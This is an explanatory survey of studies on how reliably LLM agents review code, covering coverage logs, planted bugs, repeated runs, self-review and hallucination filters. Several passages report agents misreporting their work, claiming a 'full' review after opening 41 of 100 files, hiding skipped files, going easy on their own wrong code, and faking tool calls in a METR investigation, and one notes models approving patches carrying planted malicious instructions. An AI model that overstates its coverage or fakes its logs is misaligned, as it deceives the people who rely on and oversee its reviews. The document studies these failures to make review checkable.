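*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) compared agents' reports on five large reading tasks with logs of what they had opened. Three of the tasks were code reviews, including a security audit of a billing service with 100 files and a decision on whether to release a payments service with 221. The other two used mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. Every task fitted within the commercial models' context windows, and the security audit filled only 3.5% of the smallest, so lack of room can't explain any files those models left unopened.

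The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent's tools had returned at least one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). Claude Opus 4.8 judged how the report from each of these runs described its coverage. The last column gives the share of planted defects that the agents failed to report.

| Coverage | Runs | Planted defects missed |
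|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 58% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 622 (80%) misled the reader by claiming full coverage or failing to disclose the gap. In the security audit, Claude Fable 5 wrote that it had read "the full service source" after opening 41 of the 100 files. Three of the four planted defects were in files it never opened, and it reported none of the four. GPT-5.6-terra's statement that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service was true but misleading, because compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents, and it had never opened 85 of the modules.

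Agents missed the most defects in reviews where they admitted a gap, but readers of those reviews at least knew there was more to check. The tasks also affect these percentages, because agents admitted gaps more often in the proof task, where the planted defects were especially hard to find.

Even when an agent had seen every line needed to recognise a defect, it reported the defect only 83% of the time. In the proof task, some models that approved a faulty proof had restated the wrong step in its correct form, as if they had recognised a familiar argument and stopped checking the text.

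Smyth and colleagues also told six of the models either to divide the work among subagents (helper agents) or to do it all themselves. With subagents, the models found 70% of the planted defects instead of 50%. Far fewer reviews were incomplete, though the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 81% to 94%. Delegation still helped overall, reducing the number of misleading reviews from 276 to 183 out of 600 done each way.

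The researchers suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, since a grader who sees only the final report can't tell whether the agent did the work. They did not test this. They made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the 68% is not an estimate for ordinary reviews.

### Stopping after the first bug

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test based on 40 past audits of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Agents asked to list the vulnerabilities sometimes stopped after finding one, though OpenAI doesn't report how often. The agents did better when asked to steal the funds, perhaps because that task has an obvious end point, while an auditor gets no signal that the last bug has been found.

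Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, ran 26 combinations of model, settings and agent software on the same 40 projects, which contain 120 known vulnerabilities. The best combination used Claude Opus 4.6 and found 57 vulnerabilities in 30 of the projects, an average of 1.9 in each. The agent may have stopped early in those projects, or the vulnerabilities it missed may have been harder to find. In one project, none of the 26 combinations found either of the two vulnerabilities, and Opus marked the vulnerable component as secure.

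More effort did not reliably help. In OpenAI's own agent software, GPT-5.3-Codex found 33 vulnerabilities at low effort and 27 at high effort. Peng and colleagues ran most combinations only once, so chance may explain the gap. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company, found that at least four "high severity" entries in EVMbench's answer key could not be exploited in practice. EVMbench also scores only recall, so false findings do not lower an agent's score.

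Agents can also find one instance of a flaw and miss the others. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models on ten small JavaScript programs. In the largest, Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort found only one of three missing resource limits and none of the known path-traversal flaws, with the same results in all five runs. A static analyser applies its rule to every matching line, so it is better suited to this kind of search. Tal and colleagues work for Snyk, which sells such an analyser, and they used its findings as the answer key.

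### Wrong patches that Claude approved

Agents also approve wrong code in the benchmark BOBA-Bench, but the November 2026 study by Shen and colleagues records what the approving reviewers had noticed. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 wrote the 810 reviews of Django patches at low, medium and high effort, which controls how much a model thinks and uses tools before it answers. For each review, the model received the original bug report and the patched code but had no internet access. It was told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

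The original labels, based on two sets of tests, marked 60 patches as wrong and 30 as correct. After the reviews, the researchers rechecked all 90 against written rules. They relabelled eight wrong patches as correct, mostly because the tests were too specific, and three correct patches as wrong after finding inputs that the official fix handled and the patches didn't. This left 55 wrong and 35 correct. Correcting labels after seeing the verdicts could favour the reviewers, but the study's conclusions about effort were the same with the original labels.

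| Model | Wrong patches approved: low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches rejected: low, medium, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 (67%) | 26 (47%) | 25 (45%) | 2, 2, 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 (65%) | 33 (60%) | 27 (49%) | 2, 3, 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 (78%) | 35 (64%) | 28 (51%) | 2, 7, 4 |

Higher effort caught more wrong patches in every model, although the evidence for Sonnet was weaker. Opus gained almost everything between low and medium.

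Some low-effort approvals involved very little checking. At low effort, Opus approved 18 of its 90 patches without producing any thinking text, and no model rejected a patch when it skipped thinking. Twelve of the 18 patches were correct, so counting errors makes those 12 approvals look like good reviews.

However, inattention does not explain most of the 290 approvals of wrong patches. Two Claude models sorted the comments in those reviews, and a third run settled some of their disagreements.

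| What the approving review contained | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A specific functional concern | 163 | 56% |
| Only hedged remarks | 21 | 7% |
| No concern | 106 | 37% |

In 111 of the 290 cases, the comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. A team that reads only the verdict would miss these comments. Treating every stated concern as a rejection would catch more wrong patches but would probably also block more correct ones. The number of correct patches it would block is unknown because Shen and colleagues didn't sort the comments on correct patches that the models approved.

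Some of these approvals may have been right. Of the 290 approvals, 188 were for 32 wrong patches whose failing tests may require more than the bug report does. A reviewer that noticed the behaviour those tests require and decided that nobody had asked for it may have been reasonable.

For the six patches where the bug report clearly required the tested behaviour, the models approved the patch in 17 of 54 reviews (31%), compared with 188 of 288 (65%) for the disputed patches. Without the 32 disputed patches, Opus's false acceptance rate at high effort falls to 8 out of 23 (35%), and the advantage of high over low effort is no longer statistically clear for any model. Six patches are too few to justify replacing the overall rate of 59%. Another Claude run judged what each bug report required, and no person checked its judgments.

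Of the 315 reviews of correct patches, 27 were false alarms, but by the coders' count at most three of those were hallucinated findings. In 18 of the 27, the reviewer described a real defect that Django's official fix shares. Five described a real defect outside the scope of the bug report, and one described a real defect within it. Only one described a defect that does not occur, and the coders could not verify the other two.

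Opus had memorized many of the official fixes during training, which may have contributed to the bad approvals. It approved 34 of 48 wrong patches (71%) when its review drew on a memorized fix, and 54 of 117 (46%) otherwise. It may have approved patches because they resembled the memorized fix, but the patches in those reviews may also have been harder to judge.

### Different findings from identical runs

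Monperrus describes agent reviews as "deterministic", meaning that the same code always gets the same review. When Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 reviews at high effort, no verdict changed, but with so few repeats, up to 16% of verdicts could still be unstable. Lists of findings vary much more than verdicts do.

An agent makes many small choices as it works, such as which file to open next, and each involves some chance. *Agentic Security* (2026) calculates an upper limit on how often two runs can match throughout by taking the largest probability that any one choice comes out the same way twice and raising it to the power of the number of choices. With a probability of 99% and 500 choices, two runs would match throughout less than 1% of the time. They can still reach the same findings by different routes, so the useful comparison is between their findings.

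Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, got different findings from repeated scans of the same code. In their system, ordinary software lists every place in a program that matches a pattern from past vulnerabilities, and a model then judges each place. They scanned Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with GPT-5-mini, which judged the same 8,115 places each time. Single runs reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together the runs reported 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one. Nearly all of the variation came from the model changing its verdict on the same code.

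Confirmed vulnerabilities also vary between runs. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compares two runs for each of several models. GLM-5.3 found 127 confirmed vulnerabilities in one run and 115 in the other. Of the 160 distinct vulnerabilities, 82 (51%) appeared in both runs. Across the models, this proportion ranged from 35% to 83%. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results in three identical runs.

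Tal and colleagues ran five Claude configurations five times on each program. Of the 158 findings that matched Snyk's answer key, 134 appeared in all five runs, compared with 22 of the 161 extra findings. Half of the extra findings appeared just once. The comparison favours the matched findings because they only had to name the right type of vulnerability, while an extra finding counted as the same only if it gave the same file and line.

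A persistent finding can also be false. One of the test programs builds a database command from user input and passes it to this function:

```js
function dbQuery(sql) {
  console.log("Query:", sql);
  return [];
}
```

The function only prints the text, so no database receives the command. The models reported SQL injection in all 25 runs on this program, and also in all 25 runs on another program, where the flaw is probably real and Snyk's analyser had missed it.

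### What repeated runs find

Suppose that each run has a probability *p* of finding a particular bug, and that the runs are independent. One run misses the bug with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one run finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In Heelan's test on the Linux file-sharing code, o3 found the known vulnerability in 8 of 100 runs and made 28 false reports, so the chance *p* that a run finds the vulnerability is about 0.08, and each run adds 0.28 false reports on average.

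| Runs | Chance of finding the bug | Expected false reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 34% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 57% | 2.8 |
| 28 | 90% | 7.8 |

Some of the false reports would be duplicates of each other.

False findings accumulate by the same formula, since each also has some chance of appearing in a run. The number of real bugs is limited, however, while a model can keep inventing new objections. In Tal and colleagues' test, all five configurations together produced an average of 71 different extra findings per round of runs, and 161 over five rounds. The matched findings could only grow from about 139 to 158 at most. (Some of the extra findings were real, such as the SQL injection that Snyk had missed.)

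Keeping only findings that appear in at least two runs would remove many one-off errors, but also real bugs that the model rarely finds, as strict filters can. If the model has a probability of *p* = 0.08 of finding a bug in each run, the chance that the bug appears in at least two of ten runs is 19%, compared with 57% for at least one.

The formula also overestimates what reruns will find when the model never checks some of the bugs. The version of Pillow that Wu and colleagues used contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later, but only five were among the places that the model judged. A typical run reported one of those five, so *p* is about 0.2, and the formula predicts that ten runs would find 4.5 of them on average. The ten runs found four. No number of reruns would have found the other 16, for which *p* was zero, because the software that chose the places to check had never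 listed them or had filtered them out.

### Making coverage checkable

An LLM reviewer's statement that it read everything is weak evidence, so a team needs a record that doesn't depend on that statement. One option is to have ordinary software create a table with a row for every file before the review, then fill it in from the agent's tool log. The following example is invented.

| File | Lines shown to the model | Result |
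|---|---|---|
| `auth/session.py` | 212 of 212 | One finding |
| `billing/refund.py` | 40 of 310 | No finding |
| `billing/export.py` | 0 of 95 | Not reviewed |

Without the ledger, the second and third files would look the same in the final report, since neither has a finding. If the model filled in the ledger itself, the entries would also need to be checked.

Wu and colleagues' system records a verdict for each suspicious place instead of each file. The model can answer "unknown", and the record shows which places have no verdict. In one of the ten Pillow runs, 21 places never got one. But the record covers only the places on the system's list. That list had 8,115 places and left out 16 vulnerabilities, so even a perfect record would have missed them.

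A team can compare a report with a log using Smyth and colleagues' method. Their software collects the lines that occur in only one file, then searches for them in everything the agent's tools returned. A file name in a command doesn't count, because an agent can list or compile a file without seeing its contents. The share of lines read also matters, because 18% of the runs that opened every file had read less than half of the lines.

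The agent must not be able to tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

A log shows what reached the model, but not whether the model examined it properly. A team can test that directly by planting known bugs in a copy of the code, running the review and counting how many it reports. Smyth and colleagues first checked that each bug was a fair test. A model given only the relevant files had to report the bug, and had to report nothing once they had fixed it. If the evidence was spread over several files, the model also had to report nothing when any of those files was missing.

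Planting a few bugs will expose a large gap in a reviewer's coverage but can easily miss a small one. Suppose someone plants one bug in each of four files chosen at random from 100. A reviewer that opens 41 files, as Claude Fable 5 did, has less than a 3% chance of opening all four. A reviewer that opens 95 has an 81% chance, so the test would usually miss the five unopened files, which anyone could find by checking a log of the files opened. Planted bugs may also be easier to spot than natural ones, in which case the reviewer's score on them would overstate its recall.

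## Whether a model catches its own mistakes

The easiest way to check a model's work is to ask the same model to review it. In same-session review, the model does this in the conversation where it produced the work. In fresh-session review, it receives the finished work in a new session, without the earlier conversation. Either kind of review can be repeated for more rounds.

What the model reviews also matters. To review its own code, a model has to find mistakes that nobody has pointed out, but to review its own findings, it only has to decide whether a specific claim about a specific piece of code is true. A model could therefore be good at checking its findings even if it is bad at finding mistakes in its code.

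Most of the evidence is about code rather than bug reports. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested review of finished programs in a fresh session. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings given in the same session with ratings given in a new one. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested repeated rounds of review on code and other documents. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* and *Mjolnir* (2026) had models recheck their own bug reports in a separate step, but only the first counts the real bugs lost in that step.

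### The debate over self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside help, and sometimes made them worse. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) concluded that models can improve their answers this way if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature is zero, which removes randomness from the model's choice of words. It covered four models and gave no error bars.

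Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and often correct themselves along the way. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes a test in which researchers inserted errors into models' mathematical reasoning. Even models that weren't trained as reasoning models could detect the errors and recover within the same answer.

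A modern model has therefore done some self-review before anyone sees its answer. The mistakes left are the ones this review missed, so a second review may well miss them too. In October 2026 Liu and Gao still described self-correction as contested, and wrote that it works best with reliable outside feedback.

### Ten models review finished code

BOBA-Bench contains 280 chains of 20 programming requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent handles each request in a new conversation, working on the code left by earlier requests. Hidden tests grade every step, but the agent never sees the results. The ten models completed 66–84% of the requests but 51% of the chains on average, because later requests often built on a mistake that the agent had not noticed.

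For the review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models and paired each with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations (1,090 pairs) one at a time.

The reviewer worked in a fresh container, and the researchers had removed anything in the git history that could identify the author. The reviewer could write and run its own tests, within limits of 60 model calls, 45 minutes of running tools and 90 minutes in total. It then accepted the code, rejected it or abstained.

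| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 0.03 |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% | 0.04 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94% | 1% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 91% | 1% | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6.1 | 42% | 57% | 0.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 0.01 |

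(A review that ends without a decision lowers J, which is why the two GLM models score worse than their error rates suggest.)

Seven of the ten models accepted nearly everything, and the three GPT models rejected about half. On average, the models' verdicts were right 53% of the time.

The reviewers' tests rarely distinguished wrong code from correct code. In 94–98% of reviews, the model wrote tests that ran and exercised the code, but even the best reviewer's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 13% of pairs. A reviewer that misreads the request will write a test that matches its misreading. In a smaller experiment with four models, the developers' correct code passed tests written from the specification alone only 30–56% of the time.

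These results are much worse than those from the Django patches, where Opus 5.5 at high effort had a J of 0.49. The tasks differ in several ways, and no experiment isolates the reason. The mistakes in BOBA-Bench may be harder to see. Agents typically submitted their code after it passed their own tests, and in about a quarter of all failed requests the new feature worked but something older broke.

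The hidden tests are also sometimes wrong. A model that reran doubtful cases from the 4,787 failed requests attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures (17%) to tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. Even if the same share of the implementations marked wrong in the review experiment were acceptable, and Opus 5.5 had accepted all of those, its J would be only about 0.2.

### The model's own code and other models' code

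Each reviewer's 1,090 pairs included 109 of its own, and six of the ten models were more lenient on those than on the rest.

| Reviewer | Own wrong code accepted | Others' wrong code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The three GPT models | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |

For the other four models, the difference was at most five points and could be chance. These four accepted over 90% of all wrong code, which left little room for favouritism.

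The GPT models also rejected 14–34% of their own correct implementations, compared with 45–61% of other models'. Their recall was 30–36 points lower on their own code and their false alarm rate 27–31 points lower, so J, the difference between the two, changed little. They were more lenient with their own code but no better at judging it. Opus 5.5 rejected at most 9% of its own wrong code, so its J on its own code cannot exceed 0.09.

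Nobody told the models which code was theirs. They may have recognised their own style, but Cuadron and Gupta did not test a simpler explanation. A vague request can be read in more than one way, and a model probably reads it the same way when reviewing code as when writing it. It would then accept its own version and object to versions based on another reading, whether or not they are correct.

### One message from outside

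Cuadron and Gupta also ran a version of the chains in which the agent was told after each failed request only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the code. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. But the repairs also raised by 3–9 points the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point.

In a separate test with five models, the message led to a successful repair in 29–45% of cases. After a successful repair, the next request failed 3–12% of the time, compared with 23–31% after an unsuccessful one. Starting a new conversation on the same code without the message did not help, so the models could evidently fix many of their mistakes, but only after being told that there was one.

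GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired 30% of their mistakes after one message that gave no details, and 54–59% after eight such messages. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three messages without details.

The researchers also measured the effect of false alarms by randomly telling GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that correct work had failed. The work still passed after about 98% of the resulting unnecessary repairs. Wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most two points, while rejecting half cancelled most of the benefit of the message. A hallucinated finding could do more harm than these alarms because it names a specific defect and invites a specific change to correct code.

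### Anchoring, self-preference and shared blind spots

One proposed cause of lenient self-review is anchoring, the pull of an earlier judgement on a later one. When a model reviews its work in the same session, its input still contains its plan, its reasons and its statement that the work is finished. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a study by Ken Tsui in which 14 open, non-reasoning models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when a user presented them.

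Khullar and colleagues tested whether models catch their own mistakes by keeping a piece of work fixed and changing where it appeared in the conversation. Models wrote patches for SWE-bench issues and rated their correctness, and the benchmark's tests showed which patches worked. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so random ratings would score about 0.5.

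| Where the model rated its patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New conversation, patch in the user's message | 0.99 |
| Same conversation, next turn | 0.92 |
| Same response as the patch | 0.89 |

The scores fell mainly because the models rated broken patches more favorably. In one security test, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented malicious instructions planted in the repository.

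Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference, usually less than half a point out of ten. For code, the bias was also much weaker when another model had written the text in the model's own turn. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias in Claude Sonnet 4, the model used for that comparison. The newest of the ten models tested was GPT-5, and the conversations were short, so it is unknown how large the effect would be in a current agent after hours of work.

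BOBA-Bench also used new conversations, and its reviewers were close to chance, so an AUROC of 0.99 does not show that a new conversation solves the problem. Khullar and colleagues had each model write its patch in a single pass, so many of the mistakes may have been obvious, whereas the agents in BOBA-Bench could run and test their code before submitting it. Song also found that reviewing in a new session had no reliable advantage over a single review in the same session.

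Another proposed cause is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good work by others. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tests this for code by having models choose between two solutions without knowing which model wrote which. Claude chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 11.8 percentage points more often than a neutral judge did. Much of this gap came from a preference for documented code. When only one solution had a docstring (a description at the top of a function), Claude picked that one 84% of the time. DeepSeek, which writes terse code, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing. After the researchers removed such style differences, no model significantly favoured its own code. Self-preference of this kind is therefore unlikely to explain why models approve their own bugs, though bugs in well-documented code may get an easier review.

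When a model reviews its own code in a new session, it no longer has the earlier conversation, but it still has the same knowledge, habits and blind spots. In one BOBA-Bench chain, GPT-5.6 had to make some decorators (wrappers that change how a function behaves) work in combination. The project's history showed that the latest commit had only just added them, so GPT-5.6 concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve and redesigned them. That commit was its own work on an earlier request, and the redesign broke two of that request's tests. A new GPT-5.6 session that read the same history could easily reach the same conclusion and approve the change.

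### Repeated rounds

Song planted five errors in each of 30 Korean-language documents: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. Claude Opus 4.6, which had also written the documents, reviewed them once or twice, always in separate sessions. In one version of the second round, the reviewer saw only the document. In another, it also saw questions from the first round and answers from a session that played the author.

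| Review | Planted errors found, per document | False findings, per document | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 2.64 | 5.23 | 53% | 30% |
| Two rounds, with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 61% | 20% |
| Two rounds, second from scratch | 3.10 | 9.70 | 62% | 17% |

A second round with questions and answers raised the number of false findings by 62%. It also raised recall, although *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) later summarised this result as showing no improvement in recall. The first round produced two false findings for each real one, while the second produced about nine for each new real one.

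According to Song, a reviewer under pressure to find something new will invent it. In one of the code samples, a second round added seven findings. One was real, and the other six were matters of style, hypothetical edge cases and speculation about performance. The prompt probably contributed, because the question-and-answer version included an instruction to focus on finding new errors. Neither version included a request to reconsider the first list and withdraw wrong findings, so the experiment tested a second search rather than the model's ability to check its own work.

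The numbers warrant caution. Song's matching software counted every finding that did not match a planted error as false, even if it described a real flaw. He checked 20 borderline cases by hand and agreed with the software on all of them, though 20 is a small sample. He later audited a related experiment on the same documents and excluded one run because 92% of its finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The audit covered different sessions from those in the table, but Song says he no longer relies on the conclusions of his earlier reports, including the one on repeated rounds.

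### Models that recheck their own bug reports

There is very little direct evidence on whether a model can filter out its own hallucinated findings. The Reflexion reviewer in CR-Bench revised its own comments and ended with more noise, but its instructions were to keep a comment when in doubt.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (October 2026) has the best test. In it, 24 combinations of model and agent software searched the code of a service that passes requests to language models. Each model then reviewed its own findings in a separate session, with a slightly different prompt, and labelled each one true, false, already fixed or uncertain. The researchers also reviewed the discarded findings, which normally nobody looks at again.

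| Later verdict on findings the model had rejected | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 680 | 55% |
| False | 541 | 44% |
| Uncertain | 11 | 1% |

More than half of the findings the models rejected were real, but the models often kept another report of the same bug. After the researchers merged duplicate reports, the models had kept 3,979 confirmed bugs and lost 455, or about 10% of the total.

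The check removed hundreds of false findings. It was better than random deletion, since 44% of the rejected findings were false, compared with 6% to 35% of the security findings kept, depending on the model. This comparison is rough because the figures for kept findings also count unresolved findings and leave out duplicates. Many false findings survived, so a finding that its own model has confirmed still needs another check.

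*Mjolnir* describes a system that searches firmware and hardware designs for vulnerabilities. Agents running on the same model propose findings and review them. The first review rejected 47% of the findings with Gemini 4 Argon, 71% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The three models proposed similar numbers of findings, about 30 per run for Flash, so Sonnet would have kept only about one per run. Sonnet's agents also used their tools far less often than the Gemini agents did, which suggests that they rejected many findings without looking closely at the code. No expert labelled the rejected findings, so it is unclear whether Sonnet recognised its own false alarms or threw away real vulnerabilities.

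## Filters that check each finding against the code

A filter takes one finding and some code, and returns "keep" or "drop". It can remove false findings, but it doesn't search for bugs the reviewer missed. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe an early example at ByteDance in *BitsAI-CR*. They first tried to train their reviewer not to hallucinate, and when that wasn't enough, they trained a second model to accept or reject each comment. The system reached 75% precision. The team prioritized precision over recall because developers stop reading comments when there are too many or too many are wrong.

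### From a comment to a verdict

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues give an example of a Java change that logs the length of a request's authorization header. The AI reviewer advised calling `isPresent()` on the `Optional` that `getHeader` returns. (An `Optional` is a wrapper for a value that may be missing.) A filter could check the comment in five steps:

1. Extract the claim. The advice depends on `getHeader` returning an `Optional`.
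2. Retrieve the lines that the comment refers to.
3. Test whether the names and file paths exist. `getHeader` is in the diff, and `isPresent()` is a real Java method.
4. Trace the data. The new code calls `.length()` on the value from `getHeader`. An `Optional` has no such method, so the value must be ordinary text.
5. Decide. The claim is false, so the filter drops the comment.

Ordinary software can do the third step without a model. This check would have caught the curl report about a nonexistent function and the SQLite advisory that cited line 3555 of a 2,706-line file. But the software must search the right version of the code, including libraries and generated files, or it will drop true findings. Passing the check is also weak evidence that a finding is correct, since most wrong findings cite real code.

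Tracing data takes more work. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, use this example, shortened here:

```java
map.put("keyA", "a_Value");   // fixed text
map.put("keyB", param);       // text from the user
String bar = (String) map.get("keyA");
Runtime.getRuntime().exec("echo " + bar);
```

The static analysers CodeQL and Semgrep both warned that a user could inject a command into one program. They detected that user text enters a map and that a value from the map reaches the command line, but they don't track which key each value is stored under. The warning was false because that value, `bar`, comes from `keyA`, which only holds fixed text. In another program, the dangerous branch runs only if 7 × 18 + 106 is at most 200. An agent calculated that the total is 232, so the branch never runs.

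### HalluJudge

HalluJudge, which Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tested at the software company Atlassian, treats a comment as a set of claims. A claim is grounded if the diff fully supports it, and a single ungrounded claim makes the whole comment a hallucination. A model scores each comment from 0 (fully aligned with the diff) to 4 (completely misaligned). The researchers compared four ways of prompting it:

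- Direct assessment gives the model only the definition and the scale.
- Few-shot assessment adds five examples, one for each score.
- Multi-step reasoning adds a procedure for tracing each claim to lines of the diff.
- Tree of thoughts has the model look for evidence that the comment is grounded, look for evidence that it isn't, match each claim to the diff, check whether the comment strays beyond the change, and then weigh the results.

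The test set had 143 AI-written comments on Atlassian pull requests, and human annotators judged 32 of them hallucinated. Tree of thoughts with Gemini 3 did best, with precision, recall and F1 all at 0.85. Direct assessment had an F1 of 0.82 and cost about $0.009 per comment, compared with $0.014 for tree of thoughts. With GPT-5.1, F1 ranged from 0.67 to 0.76.

HalluJudge's reported recall of 0.85 is impossible with 32 hallucinated comments, since catching 27 would give 0.84 and catching 28 would give 0.88. The published figures may be averages that also count the sound comments. If so, the share of hallucinations that HalluJudge caught is unknown, and the 0.85 should be compared with the 0.78 that a filter would get by keeping every comment.

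Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared HalluJudge's labels with developers' reactions to 557 comments, 370 of which had a thumbs-up. When HalluJudge used direct assessment with Gemini 3, 69% of the comments it labeled as grounded had a thumbs-up, and it labeled 65% of the thumbs-up comments as grounded. The reported 67% agreement is the average of these two figures.

Keeping all 557 comments would have scored 66% on the first measure and 100% on the second. These figures imply that HalluJudge would have dropped about 208 comments, of which developers had liked about 130 (62%), nearly the same share as overall. A thumbs-up is weak evidence that a comment is true, but this test gives little reason to think that HalluJudge removes the comments developers dislike.

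One reason may be that HalluJudge checks comments only against the diff, while whether a bug exists may depend on the rest of the program. A correct warning that the change will crash a caller in another file has no support in the diff, so the filter may drop it. A false warning can also look grounded, like the one about division by zero in the Rust function `average` if the definition of `Count` is outside the diff.

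The text a filter reads can also mislead it. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a case where an outdated code comment misled both the model that explained a vulnerability and the model that judged the explanation. The paper's remedy is to make the first model fill in a structured trace so that software can check each step. For example, the trace might state where the program frees a pointer and where it uses that pointer again.

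### Filtering the warnings of static analysers

Most tests of filters use warnings from static analysers. Xiong and Zhang compared three agent frameworks (software that lets a model open files and run commands) with a single prompt. Their main test was the OWASP Benchmark, which has 1,415 small Java programs with a vulnerability and 1,325 without. At least one of four analysers flagged 1,303 of the safe programs. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, left false alarms on 6.3% of the safe programs, compared with 23% for a single prompt to the same model. This combination also wrongly dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real vulnerabilities it checked.

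The losses varied by type of flaw. The agent dropped about 1% of the SQL injections but 77% of the weak encryption and 85% of the weak hashing. The agent can trace the path of an SQL injection from the user to the database, but judging whether an encryption method is too weak takes outside knowledge. The agent sometimes dismissed such warnings as advice on best practice.

DeepSeek Chat did worse in SWE-agent than with a single prompt. In 145 cases, it correctly judged a safe program to be safe with the single prompt but labeled it vulnerable in SWE-agent, often because of something that was not in the warning, such as a missing cookie setting. The agent had switched from checking the warning to looking for new bugs.

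Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested filters on 433 warnings from Tencent's advertising software, of which 105 were real. The best filter, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to list the conditions under which the program would reach the reported error. An agent then looks up the code it needs to judge whether they can all hold at once. The table gives results from both studies, including two samples of 50 warnings from real projects. (Some runs in the Vul4J sample did not finish.)

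| Filter | Warnings | False alarms removed | Real flaws dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | OWASP Benchmark | 94% of 1,303 | 22% of 1,411 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | Java projects (Vul4J) | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | C and C++ projects (OSS-Fuzz) | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 |
| LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | Tencent | 94% of 328 | 12% of 105 |
| LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | Tencent | 98% of 328 | 25% of 105 |

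Xiong and Zhang report the second row's result in their abstract as a false-positive identification rate of 93.3%, but they don't mention there that this configuration also discarded 12 real flaws.

In the C and C++ sample, a single prompt removed only 8 of the 22 false alarms, whether or not the researchers supplied every file that the agent had opened. When they stopped the agent from opening other files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%. At least with this model, looking for evidence step by step evidently helped more than having all the text at once.

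Du and colleagues report that a check costs at most $0.12 and takes at most two minutes. At Tencent, warnings go through up to two rounds of manual review, and a person spends about 10 minutes on each warning per round. They think LLM4PFA could replace one of these rounds, but no version reached the 90% recall that companies expect. They also say that most of Tencent's warnings involved only short pieces of code, which made the task easier. The warnings that every method got wrong were in functions about 96 lines longer than average.

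### Why a model's claims may be harder to filter

A static analyser's warning comes with a fixed rule, usually a location, and often the path that the data takes, so it is clear what the filter has to test. Analysers also tend to repeat the same mistakes, such as failing to track the keys in a map, and a developer can write instructions that tell the filter how to handle them.

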